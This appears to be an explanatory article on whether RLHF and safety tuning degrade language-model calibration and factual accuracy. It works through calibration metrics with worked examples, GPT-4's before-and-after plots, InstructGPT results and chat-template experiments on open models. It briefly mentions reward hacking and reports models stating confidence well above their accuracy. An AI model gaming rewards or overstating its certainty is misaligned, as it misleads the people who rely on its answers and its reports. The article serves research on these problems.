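# Does training for harmlessness and human preference make language models less calibrated and less accurate?

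## Calibration, factual accuracy and the stages of training

A large language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). To make a chat assistant, developers train the model further on example answers, on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, and on harmful requests that it should turn down. This training may make the model more helpful and less dangerous, but researchers have asked whether it also makes the model get more facts wrong, or sound as sure of its errors as of its correct answers.

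The worry combines three claims of very different strength. The first is that the training recipes in common use harm calibration and accuracy. The second is that training for harmlessness specifically causes the harm. The third is that any recipe would cause it. Most of the published evidence concerns the first claim, but readers can easily mistake it for support for the bolder ones.

Evidence on the newest commercial models is scarce. In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) reviewed the public reports on nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. None gave a figure for calibration, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) included one, but reports on later releases did not. Much of the detailed evidence therefore comes from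 open models, which outsiders can download and test.

### From base model to assistant

In pretraining, the first stage, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters over trillions of tokens of text so that the model gives more probability to the token that came next. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of the question "What is the capital of France?", which a base model might follow with the same question about Germany.

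Base models can already have had some training in how assistants write, so a "before" measurement may not come before all such training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents every stage of a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The team pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then "midtrained" them on 100 billion tokens of selected code, mathematics and question-answering, deliberately including instructions and worked reasoning.

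Post-training is everything after pretraining, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect conversations with good answers and train the model to imitate them. The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that only the assistant's side of the conversation normally counts. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe from Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon, used 44.5 billion tokens of examples, of which 27 billion counted toward the loss. SFT also introduces the chat template, which every later stage relies on. The template is a fixed set of special markers that separates the user's words from the assistant's.

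Preference training uses comparisons between answers instead of a single right answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to a prompt and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns to predict their picks, and developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Training on this score alone would push the language model towards odd answers that the reward model happens to score highly, so developers subtract a penalty that grows with the distance from the starting model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Both methods train the model towards answers that a judge prefers, and the judge may be another language model. Lambert thinks preference training largely changes a model's style.

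In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program replaces the judge. In *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the method under that name, the model earns a fixed reward if the program confirms its answer and nothing otherwise. The method suits mathematics, code and instructions such as "write exactly three paragraphs", but not most of what people ask a chatbot.

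Safety tuning, meaning post-training meant to make a model harmless, need not be a separate stage. Tülu 3 mixes it into the data for other stages. About 111,000 of the 939,000 prompts for SFT, nearly 12%, concern safety or other requests the model should not comply with, as do some 15% of the prompts for DPO. In Olmo 3, the drop in unsafe answers came with SFT. According to *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), the 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the harmful requests in a test called SORRY-Bench, and the model gave them to 3.0% after SFT. DPO raised the share again, and it was 3.9% for the finished chat model. On another test, AILuminate, the corresponding figures were 35.4%, 4.8% and 9.8%. Comparing Olmo 3 just before and just after DPO therefore doesn't show how making a model more harmless affects its calibration or accuracy,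 because DPO made this model slightly less harmless.

The order of the stages also varies. Chang and colleagues put RLVR for reasoning and code right after SFT and left RLHF until last to limit reward hacking, where a model learns to score well without doing the task well. They reasoned that a judge's opinion is easier to game than a unit test, so the model should spend less time training against it. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), developers often skip preference training altogether when training for reasoning and tool use. The amount of SFT data has also grown. By Lambert's account, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT used about 10,000 SFT examples, roughly a hundredth of what Tülu 3 used. "After RLHF" in a 2023 paper and "after post-training" in a 2026 paper therefore refer to rather different training.

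### Accuracy, honesty and refusal

Factual accuracy is the share of factual questions that a model answers correctly. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. A model can avoid hallucinating by abstaining, which means declining to answer because it lacks the relevant knowledge. Refusal looks similar, but it means declining because the request counts as harmful, whether or not the model has that knowledge. A careless grader may mark both as wrong, so that a model that only declines more often than before seems to have lost knowledge.

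A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, give the example of 100 predictions, each made with confidence 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. Calibration is measured over many answers, and a well-calibrated model can still often be wrong. When Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, trained a model on calibration alone, it drifted towards random guessing among four options, with a calibration error close to zero and an accuracy of 25%.

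"Calibrated" has a different meaning in some work on DPO. DPO widens only the *difference* between two answers, so the probability of the preferred answer can fall during training if that of the rejected one falls faster. To prevent this, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, tied the rewards implicit in the model's probabilities to a fixed scale and called the result "calibrated". They note that this refers to the size of the rewards, not to whether confident answers are right.

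A single training run can affect these quantities differently. Lambert and colleagues tested their 8-billion-parameter model after each stage. DPO, the preference-training stage, raised its score from 46.8 to 56.1 on TruthfulQA, whose questions tempt the model to repeat popular misconceptions. Its score on PopQA, a test of plain factual recall, stayed at 29.3, and its safety score dropped from 93.1 to 87.2. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the same stage added 12 points on TruthfulQA and lowered the PopQA score by 2.3. Depending on the model and test chosen, one could report that preference training makes models more truthful, leaves their knowledge unchanged or makes them forget. Accuracy may also stay the same while confidence changes. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on multiple-choice exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it, but those figures don't measure its calibration.

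### Where a confidence figure comes from

The most direct source is the token probabilities. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

P(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2) × … × p(last token)

Multiplying token probabilities gives long answers very low scores, so researchers often use the geometric mean instead. Confidence is easier to measure on multiple-choice tests, where researchers take the model's probabilities for the letters A, B, C and D and rescale them to add up to 1.

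Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The samples depend on the temperature, a setting that flattens the model's probabilities when above 1 and sharpens them when below 1. At a very low temperature, almost any model gives consistent answers. Because the same answer can be worded in many ways, a common refinement groups the samples by meaning and computes the entropy over the groups. This "semantic entropy" is zero if all the samples mean the same thing. Finally, one can ask the model how sure it is, and a reply such as "80% sure" is called its verbalized confidence.

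Token probabilities, agreement among repeated samples and stated percentages can disagree about how confident a model is. Probability is split among wordings such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so a model may give each wording a low probability even if it never gets the fact wrong. Repeated samples can agree on an error, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) notes. A stated percentage is also text, so style can influence it as it does any other sentence.

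In practice, a model's stated confidence and its token probabilities often differ a lot. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found an average correlation of 0.135 across individual questions. Stated confidence varies especially little in small chat models. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. An audit, *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), found that stated confidence was 25 to 60 percentage points higher than token confidence on the same questions. But *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) found that GPT-4's stated probabilities were much better calibrated than its token probabilities, so neither measure is more trustworthy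 in general.

An experiment in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests why a model's stated confidence can differ from the confidence implied by its token probabilities. Researchers recorded the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, just before it answered. From that activity they could predict both kinds of confidence, including much of the variation in each that the other did not account for. This suggests that both measures capture only part of a richer internal signal, although that signal separated right answers from wrong ones only modestly. A model's stated confidence may therefore become less reliable without its token probabilities becoming less informative, so claims about "calibration" should specify which measure they use.

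### Three measures and a worked example

Each of the usual measures needs two things per answer: a confidence and a verdict, right or wrong. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by confidence, often ten of equal width, and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

The sum runs over the bins, n is the number of answers in a bin, and N is the number of all answers. Zero is perfect. The Brier score needs no bins. With p for the confidence and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

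Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − y)²

and lower is better. It is a proper scoring rule, which means that its expected value is best when the stated probability is the true one. AUROC ignores the numbers and looks only at their order. It is the chance that a right answer, drawn at random, has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. At 0.5 the confidence does not discriminate at all.

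Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 50 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 50 at confidence 0.5, of which 25 are right. Confidence equals accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is 0. For the Brier score, the 45 right answers at 0.9 contribute 0.01 each and the 5 wrong ones 0.81 each, for a total of 4.5. The 50 answers at 0.5 contribute 0.25 each, or 12.5 in total. The Brier score is therefore 17/100, or 0.17. AUROC compares each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which makes 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and 850 pairs are ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives 1,550, and 1,550/2,100 is about 0.74.

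Suppose further training leaves the model's answers unchanged but raises its confidence to 0.95 on all of them. Accuracy is still 70%. All the answers fall into one bin, with a gap of 0.25 between confidence and accuracy. The Brier score rises to about 0.27, and AUROC drops to 0.5 because every pair is tied. The model's exam score would not change, but a user could no longer use its confidence to decide which answers to check. The table adds two variations on the same 100 answers.

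| Confidence on the two groups | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 70% | 0 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 and 0.95 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 and 0.91 | 70% | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |

Confidences of 0.99 and 0.91 are as inflated on average as a uniform 0.95 and have the same ECE, but they still show which answers are more likely to be right. Somebody with a set of test questions could work out that 0.91 means "even odds" and correct the numbers. Correcting a uniform 0.95 can't recover which answers are more likely to be right. ECE also gives a perfect score to the model in the row with 0.7 throughout, which attaches its average accuracy to every answer. The Brier score for that model is 0.21, worse than the 0.17 for a model whose confidence matches its accuracy in each group of answers.

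Abstention can also make the figures diverge. If the original model declined the 50 questions it has a 50% chance of getting right, its errors would fall from 30 to 5 and its accuracy on the questions it attempts would rise to 90%, but its accuracy over all 100 questions would fall to 45%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is.

### Why figures from different papers do not line up

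Grouping answers into bins can hide calibration errors. For example, a model might give 50 answers at confidence 0.82, all of them right, and 50 at 0.88, of which 35 are right. With ten bins, all 100 answers fall in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the ECE is 0. With twenty bins, the two groups fall in separate bins and the ECE is 0.18. Binning can also make a well-calibrated model look miscalibrated. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 50 answers at confidence 0.5, it will rarely get exactly 25 right, and chance alone produces an average gap of nearly 0.06. This is why, in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the usual estimate was most biased for perfectly calibrated models. Bins with equal numbers of answers worked better in that paper than bins of equal width. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021)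 reports that, for image classifiers, the bias also depends on the model's accuracy. This complicates comparisons before and after training, since training may change accuracy too.

Even the formula for calibration error varies between papers. *Just Ask for Calibration* squares the gap in each bin, which would turn the 0.25 of the worked example into 0.0625. In multiple-choice tests, the result also depends on whether one scores only the option the model picks or averages the error over all four, including those to which the model rightly gives almost no probability. Xiao and colleagues computed both for the same DPO-trained model on the same questions and got 0.195 with the first method and 0.095 with the second.

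The wording of the prompt can affect measured calibration more than any of this. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took the answers of five open chat models to questions from four datasets, held them fixed, and measured the token probability of each answer after different prompts. The mean was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and its probability. AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757. Kim and Kang were studying whether stated or token confidence is better calibrated, and changing the prompt moved the difference in ECE between the two by 0.287 on average. A stricter rule for correct answers moved it by up to 0.181, and a different ECE estimator by at most 0.027.

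This also affects comparisons within a single paper. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean ECE for stated confidence was 0.191 in base models and 0.287 in tuned ones. But the base models' prompts included two worked examples, which those models need to keep to the format, while the tuned models' prompts had an instruction instead. The gap is probably real, but it is harder to say how much of it comes from the training. A difference between two stages tested in the same way is more informative than any single figure, and comparing an ECE of 0.10 from one paper with 0.20 from another is of very little use.

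### Side effect or strict trade-off

If the measurements are sound and post-training does make a model worse calibrated, this may be a side effect that different data or a different reward would have prevented. It may instead be a strict trade-off, in which doing better on one goal always means doing worse on the other.

Xiao and colleagues gave the distinction a mathematical form for calibration and accuracy. They define a threshold as the highest accuracy a model can reach with an ECE of exactly zero. Models below the threshold are "calibratable", meaning they can be perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above it, some calibration error is unavoidable. The preference-trained models they tested were typically below the threshold, which makes their overconfidence an avoidable side effect. The framework is helpful, but Xiao and colleagues concede that nobody knows where the threshold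 lies for a given architecture. It also applies only to the probabilities as the model produces them. If those probabilities can be replaced afterwards, reporting the model's average accuracy for every answer usually brings the ECE of the chosen answer to zero. A strict trade-off would therefore have to show up in the Brier score or AUROC as well.

The two claims need different evidence. To establish a side effect, it is enough to show that one model is worse after a training step than before it. Attributing the effect to harmlessness training in particular would call for two copies of the same model, trained alike except that only one saw the safety examples. A strict trade-off is a claim about every possible training recipe, so no number of damaged models can prove it, but a single recipe that fully achieves both goals would refute it. There is also a middle case that matters a good deal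 to developers, in which the harm is avoidable but only with more data, more computing or some loss elsewhere.

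## GPT-4 before and after human-feedback training

The best-known comparison of a model's calibration before and after RLHF is a pair of plots in OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4. Developers of large commercial models seldom publish figures for both the base model and the finished product, so people still cite the plots as evidence that RLHF damages calibration.

### The calibration plots

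OpenAI tested GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a large collection of four-option exam questions on subjects from law to physics. Researchers sorted the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the letters A, B, C and D into bins and checked how often the letters in each bin were right. They did this on the same questions for the base model and the model after RLHF. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 before RLHF and 0.074 after, roughly ten times as high.

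An error of 0.074 sounds small partly because the plots cover all four answer letters. Suppose a model is right on 86% of the questions, about GPT-4's published score on MMLU, and always gives its chosen letter a probability of 1. That probability is 0.14 too high on average. The other three letters get a probability of 0 but are each right about 4.7% of the time. If the ECE averages over all four letters, it comes to (0.14 + 3 × 0.047)/4, or about 0.07. A model that was always certain could therefore have about the same ECE as GPT-4 did after RLHF. OpenAI published neither the accuracy on this set of questions nor the number of predictions in each bin, so the calculation only gives a sense of scale.

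After RLHF, GPT-4's average accuracy on multiple-choice exams rose by only 0.3 points, but its truthfulness, as measured by TruthfulQA, improved a lot. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, while the RLHF model was much better. In the system card, a companion document on safety, OpenAI reported TruthfulQA accuracy of around 60%, against 30% for "an earlier version", and attributed the improvement to its work on hallucinations. As part of that work, GPT-4 rewrote answers that contained hallucinations, and OpenAI added the pairs of old and new answers to the reward model's training data. The reward therefore directly favoured truthful answers. OpenAI described no comparable step for calibration.

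RLHF made GPT-4 much better on one test of truthfulness, left its exam results about the same, and made the probabilities it assigned to answer letters less well calibrated. The calibration plots show only the last of these changes and are not evidence that RLHF made GPT-4 less truthful.

The plots also can't show which part of the training made calibration worse. Between the two measurements, OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions, write answers that people prefer and refuse harmful requests. It published no calibration figures for the steps in between, or for a GPT-4 trained without the safety data. The chat format may also have contributed, since it can raise a model's confidence by itself. The result supports the claim that a common combination of training methods harmed calibration, but it doesn't show that harmlessness training was the cause.

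### What InstructGPT had shown

A year earlier, OpenAI had measured factuality in InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions and a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the training, which used about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, ranked the models' outputs and later helped evaluate the results.

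One measure was how often a model made things up in "closed-domain" tasks, such as summarizing a text, where everything in the answer should come from the text supplied. GPT-3 did so in 41% of cases and InstructGPT in 21%. The improvement can't all be credited to preference training, because InstructGPT had also been through SFT. In the chart of results by stage, the model with SFT alone made things up less often than the models that went on to RLHF. Post-training as a whole reduced this kind of hallucination, but RLHF, its last stage, seems to have reversed some of the improvement.

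On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3, though the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size. When prompted to reply "I have no comment" if unsure, the RLHF models leaned towards truthful but uninformative answers, while GPT-3 was more inclined to state falsehoods confidently. Some of the measured truthfulness can therefore come from abstaining when unsure, which is useful but doesn't show greater knowledge.

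RLHF did lower scores on several public tests of other abilities, including two of reading comprehension and one of translation from French. Ouyang and colleagues called this an "alignment tax". They greatly reduced the losses by mixing some ordinary pretraining into the reinforcement learning, and people didn't like the answers any less. If the losses had been a strict trade-off for human preference, reducing them would have lowered preference scores, so they look more like a side effect.

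InstructGPT is also weak evidence about the effects of harmlessness training. When a request was potentially harmful, the team prioritized helpfulness during training and asked the contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first only in the final evaluations. Most of the model's performance loss therefore did not come from teaching it to refuse.

### Repairing an RLHF model with one number

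Researchers had considered the calibration of a model trained explicitly for harmlessness before GPT-4. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters and found that the larger ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, as long as the prompt labeled the options with letters. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration worse, even though these models had no RLHF.

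In what they called a quick experiment, they then tested versions of these models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. The calibration looked very poor. They weren't surprised, since reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's probability on whatever earns the most reward. But a single temperature setting of 2.5 removed most of the problem on three different tests.

A temperature T changes each option's probability as follows:

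new p = p^(1/T) / (sum of p^(1/T) over all the options)

Suppose a base model gives two options probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and options it gives 0.7 are correct 70% of the time. Suppose RLHF then sharpens these probabilities by raising each to the power 2.5. This gives about 0.410 and 0.049, and rescaling them to add up to 1 makes the first 0.410/0.459, or about 0.89. The model now assigns 89% probability to answers that are right 70% of the time. Applying a temperature of 2.5 raises 0.89 and 0.11 to the power 1/2.5, or 0.4, which gives about 0.956 and 0.410. Rescaling these returns the first option to 0.7.

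Temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the options, so the model picks the same answers and its accuracy stays the same. If a single temperature repairs the calibration, RLHF preserved the information about which answers were doubtful and stretched the gaps between the options' scores by a roughly constant factor.

Adjusting the temperature works less well when RLHF inflates the model's confidence more on some questions than on others. If RLHF raises the probabilities to the power 2.5 on some questions and 5 on others, a well-calibrated 0.7 becomes 0.89 in the first group and 0.99 in the second. A temperature of 2.5 restores the 0.89 to 0.7 but lowers the 0.99 only to about 0.84. Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that a temperature couldn't fix. Their evidence is also thin by later standards. It consists of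 calibration curves from one small experiment, which didn't compare a model trained only to be helpful with one also trained to be harmless. Still, the model they tested had been trained to be both, and its loss of calibration was largely reversible.

OpenAI published no plot of GPT-4 with an adjusted temperature. A commenter in an online discussion of the published plots noticed that the RLHF model was much better calibrated in the bins from 10% to 40% than in those from 60% to 90%. Sharpening all the probabilities by the same power could produce roughly this pattern when there are four options. If the correct probabilities are 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, raising them to the power of 2.5 and rescaling them to sum to 1 gives about 0.65 for the leading option and 0.12 for each of the others. The leading option's probability is then 25 points too high, while each of the others is only 8 points too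 low. This is a plausible explanation of GPT-4's plot, but nobody outside OpenAI could check it without the underlying predictions.

### Saying an answer and believing it

Other commenters in that discussion objected that the plots might not show any damage. A helpful assistant that assigns an 80% probability to answer A and 20% to answer B should answer "A" every time, or better still "probably A", rather than answering "B" one time in five. Always choosing A is right 80% of the time, whereas choosing in proportion to the probabilities is right only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

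On this view, RLHF changes what the letter probabilities mean. A base model's probabilities are predictions of what comes next in a document, and with a suitable prompt they come close to the chance that each answer is right. After RLHF, they are the chances that the model will *choose* each answer, and the training has favoured whichever choice people rate best. The model may then give "A" a high probability without strongly believing it, just as an exam candidate may tick a box while far from certain of the answer.

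I think the objection is right about the case it describes.

Someone who asks a chatbot to pick one option and sees only the letter it picks is no worse off when the probability of that letter rises from 0.7 to 0.89. The objection also refutes a more alarming interpretation from the same discussion, that RLHF had taught GPT-4 to lie about how sure it was, because GPT-4 made no statement about its confidence in this test.

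If the belief is still present elsewhere in the model, asking for it might recover it. *Just Ask for Calibration* partly supports this, since GPT-4's stated probabilities remained better than its answer probabilities even after the researchers adjusted the latter with a temperature. But they compared two measures of the same finished model, so they did not establish whether its stated probabilities were as good as the base model's letter probabilities. That comparison would be needed to say that nothing was lost.

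The objection doesn't help software that reads the probabilities directly. Suppose a program accepts a model's answer to a medical question if its probability is above 0.85 and otherwise sends it to a doctor. With the base model from the temperature example, an answer with a probability of 0.7 goes to the doctor. After sharpening, the same answer has a probability of 0.89, so the program accepts it, although such answers are still wrong 30% of the time. The designers can raise the threshold if they notice the problem and have test questions with known answers.

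In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 practice questions for the United States medical licensing exam and other medical tests, and used the probabilities of its answers to measure its confidence. They found GPT-4 significantly better calibrated than GPT-3.5. This shows that a model can lose calibration in post-training and still be better calibrated than its predecessor. It can't show how RLHF affected either model, because the comparison is between two different models.

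### No successor to the plots

Reporting calibration did not become a habit among developers after OpenAI published its plots. The nine model families for which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures also included DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS and Olmo 3, although their developers published results on dozens of tests of ability and safety. The review was an illustration rather than a complete survey, and the two researchers acknowledge that they may have missed isolated cases.

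The extra work hardly justifies leaving out calibration scores, since most of the tests in these reports already produce the data needed to calculate them. The GPT-4 result is also given more weight than a single comparison justifies. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as their source for the general claim that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration, although OpenAI measured only their combined effect in one model. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.5 Flash because the base models aren't public.

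## Six open models tested with and without the chat format

OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 don't show how much of the lost calibration came from training and how much from the chat format. Training changes the model's weights, which stay the same whatever the prompt, while the chat template changes only the prompt. With an open model, researchers can separate the two effects by giving the tuned model a plain document to continue, as they would a base model.

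Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested two sizes each of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, open model families from Meta, Alibaba and Google, with and without the chat format. As in OpenAI's test of GPT-4, they used questions from MMLU and measured confidence by the probabilities the models gave to the answer letters. They first gave the base and tuned versions of each model the same plain prompt. They then gave the tuned version the question again as a user's message, with the model's reply already started with the word "Answer".

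| Model and condition | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 74.0% | 0.057 | 0.123 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned, no template | 78.6% | 0.080 | 0.141 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tuned, with template | 79.3% | 0.109 | 0.143 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 49.5% | 0.062 | 0.197 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned, no template | 57.0% | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Gemma 3 4B, tuned, with template | 58.1% | 0.421 | 0.416 |
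| Average of all six, base | 68.1% | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| Average of all six, tuned, no template | 71.8% | 0.193 | 0.217 |
| Average of all six, tuned, with template | 72.9% | 0.220 | 0.232 |

On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and ECE by 0.131. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 0.027. The change in weights therefore accounts for about five sixths of the total rise in ECE. The Brier score also got worse in all six models, even though they answered more questions correctly, so the result does not depend on how ECE sorts answers into bins.

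The average hides large differences between families. In both Llama models the template accounts for about half of the rise in ECE, and in the smaller Qwen3 model for about 1% of it. Gemma 3 4B is an extreme case. A model that was right 58.1% of the time and always completely certain of its chosen letter would have an ECE of 0.419, and the tuned Gemma model's is 0.421. (The paper describes scoring all four letters, but an always-certain model would then get only about 0.21, so the published figures seem to cover the chosen letter alone. If so, they can't be compared with GPT-4's 0.074.)

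The test probably had only about 285 questions, five for each of MMLU's 57 subjects, since fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the paper are whole multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, a template effect of 0.03 in a single model could be chance, though the effect had the same sign in all six. The instruction in the chat prompt also differed slightly in wording from the one in the plain prompt. As with GPT-4, the figures don't separate the effects of training on instructions, preferences and safety data.

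### Confident errors with and without the template

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, ran a similar test with questions that the models had to answer in their own words. They asked three pairs of models 22,267 factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA and counted the wrong answers given with a confidence of at least 0.95. They measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The last column of the table is calculated from their counts.

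| Model | Base | Tuned, with template | Tuned, no template | Share of the rise that went with the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 | 49% |
| Qwen3 8B | 92 | 924 | 378 | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 | 85% |

Huang and colleagues attribute the overconfidence mainly to the weights, because even without the template the tuned models made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models. Those ratios are correct, but they don't measure the weights' share of the rise. Llama 3 made 619 more confident errors after tuning, and 529 of those disappeared when the template was removed. By that count, Mistral is the only model where the weights account for most of the rise, and their share there is just over half.

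The percentages in the last column don't isolate the template's share either. The base models' prompt contained two worked examples and an instruction to reply with only the name. The chat prompt had only the instruction, and the bare prompt had neither, although the paper describes the bare prompt as identical to the base models' prompt. Removing the template therefore also removed the request for a short answer. A model may then reply in a full sentence, in which words such as "the" and "official" often have probabilities well below 1 and pull the mean under 0.95. Some of the drop could come from longer answers rather than from removing the chat format.

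The paper's figures are also inconsistent. Its main table lists 50 confident errors for the base Qwen3 8B and 1,768 for the tuned model, but the format test lists 92 and 924. For Mistral 7B, the main table shows accuracy falling from 52.3% to 41.6% after tuning, while a breakdown by dataset shows it rising on both PopQA and TriviaQA. Until someone resolves these differences, the format test is decent evidence that both the weights and the prompt contribute to confident errors, but it is poor evidence of how much each contributes and no evidence that tuning lowers accuracy.

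### Two kinds of uncertainty

An older study shows why the worked examples matter so much. In *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models Under the Multiple-Choice Setting* (2023), He, Cui and colleagues split the probability of an answer into two factors:

P(answer) = P(answer, given the format) × P(format)

The second factor is the chance that the model replies in the expected format, such as starting with an answer letter. Suppose a base model gives a 20% chance to a reply that starts with an answer letter, and a 70% chance to B if it does. The probability of B is then 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, which is low mostly because of uncertainty about how such a document would continue, rather than about the answer. After a few worked examples, the chance of an answer letter approaches 1 and the probability of B rises to about 0.7, although the model has learned nothing about the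 question.

He and colleagues separated a model's choice of format from its choice of answer by writing the options as "(A)", "(B)" and so on. The probability of the opening bracket reflects the format, and the probability of the letter after it reflects the answer. They tested the first two generations of Llama, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the chat models built from them, Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat. With five worked examples, the larger base models were well calibrated. The chat models were overconfident with or without examples. Putting the questions and examples into a conversation left their accuracy and ECE about the same, so in these models, too, the problem was mainly in the weights rather than the chat format.

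The researchers then tried to teach a model the answer format without training it on which answer to choose. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter Llama to judge whether two questions were duplicates, and varied which tokens counted toward the loss. When only the opening bracket counted, the model learned to answer in the right format. On MMLU, a test it had not trained on, its accuracy and calibration without examples came close to those of the base model with examples. When the answer letter counted, alone or together with the bracket, the model became overconfident on MMLU.

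This is direct evidence that a model can learn an assistant's format without losing calibration, but it comes from one small model and a task in which a single token carries the format. Nobody knows how to separate the tokens that carry the format from those that carry the facts in an ordinary written answer, and He and colleagues presented the method only as a proof of concept. Still, the result suggests that the loss of calibration is a side effect of training format and answers together.

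### The model's own answer and the user's

In the MMLU test, the template raised confidence before the model had answered anything. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a larger effect of the chat format once an answer was already in the conversation. They showed the tuned models a question with one of its four options as the answer, either in the assistant's earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be correct. They measured this in three ways:

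- the probability of the word "true" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct, known as P(True);
- a percentage from 0 to 100;
- one of seven phrases from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers between 0 and 1.

Confidence was higher when the answer appeared as the assistant's own, on average by 0.158 for P(True), 0.181 for percentages and 0.268 for phrases. ECE was higher by 0.098, 0.179 and 0.261 respectively. The effect also appeared in school mathematics, on TruthfulQA and in a version of MMLU without options. In OpenAI's GPT-5.2, confidence rose by 0.076 to 0.222, depending on the method. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues call this an "ownership bias". Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have the opposite effect and favour the user's answers.

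Part of the effect may arise because the models treat an answer's appearance in the assistant's reply as evidence that it is correct. This is reasonable in normal use, where the reply contains the answer to which the model gave the highest probability. But the experimenters placed each of the four options in the reply in turn, including three wrong ones that the model would usually not have chosen. The two prompts also differed in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

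An experiment at Google DeepMind avoided the first of these problems by using answers the model had actually given. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx", and in some cases with advice from a fictitious second model. Showing the answer raised the model's confidence in it by about 0.21, although it added no information the model couldn't have worked out from the question. The model changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and in 32.5% when it was hidden. When the researchers attributed the first answer to another language model, the rates were similar, at 33.2% with the answer visible and 31.3% with it hidden.

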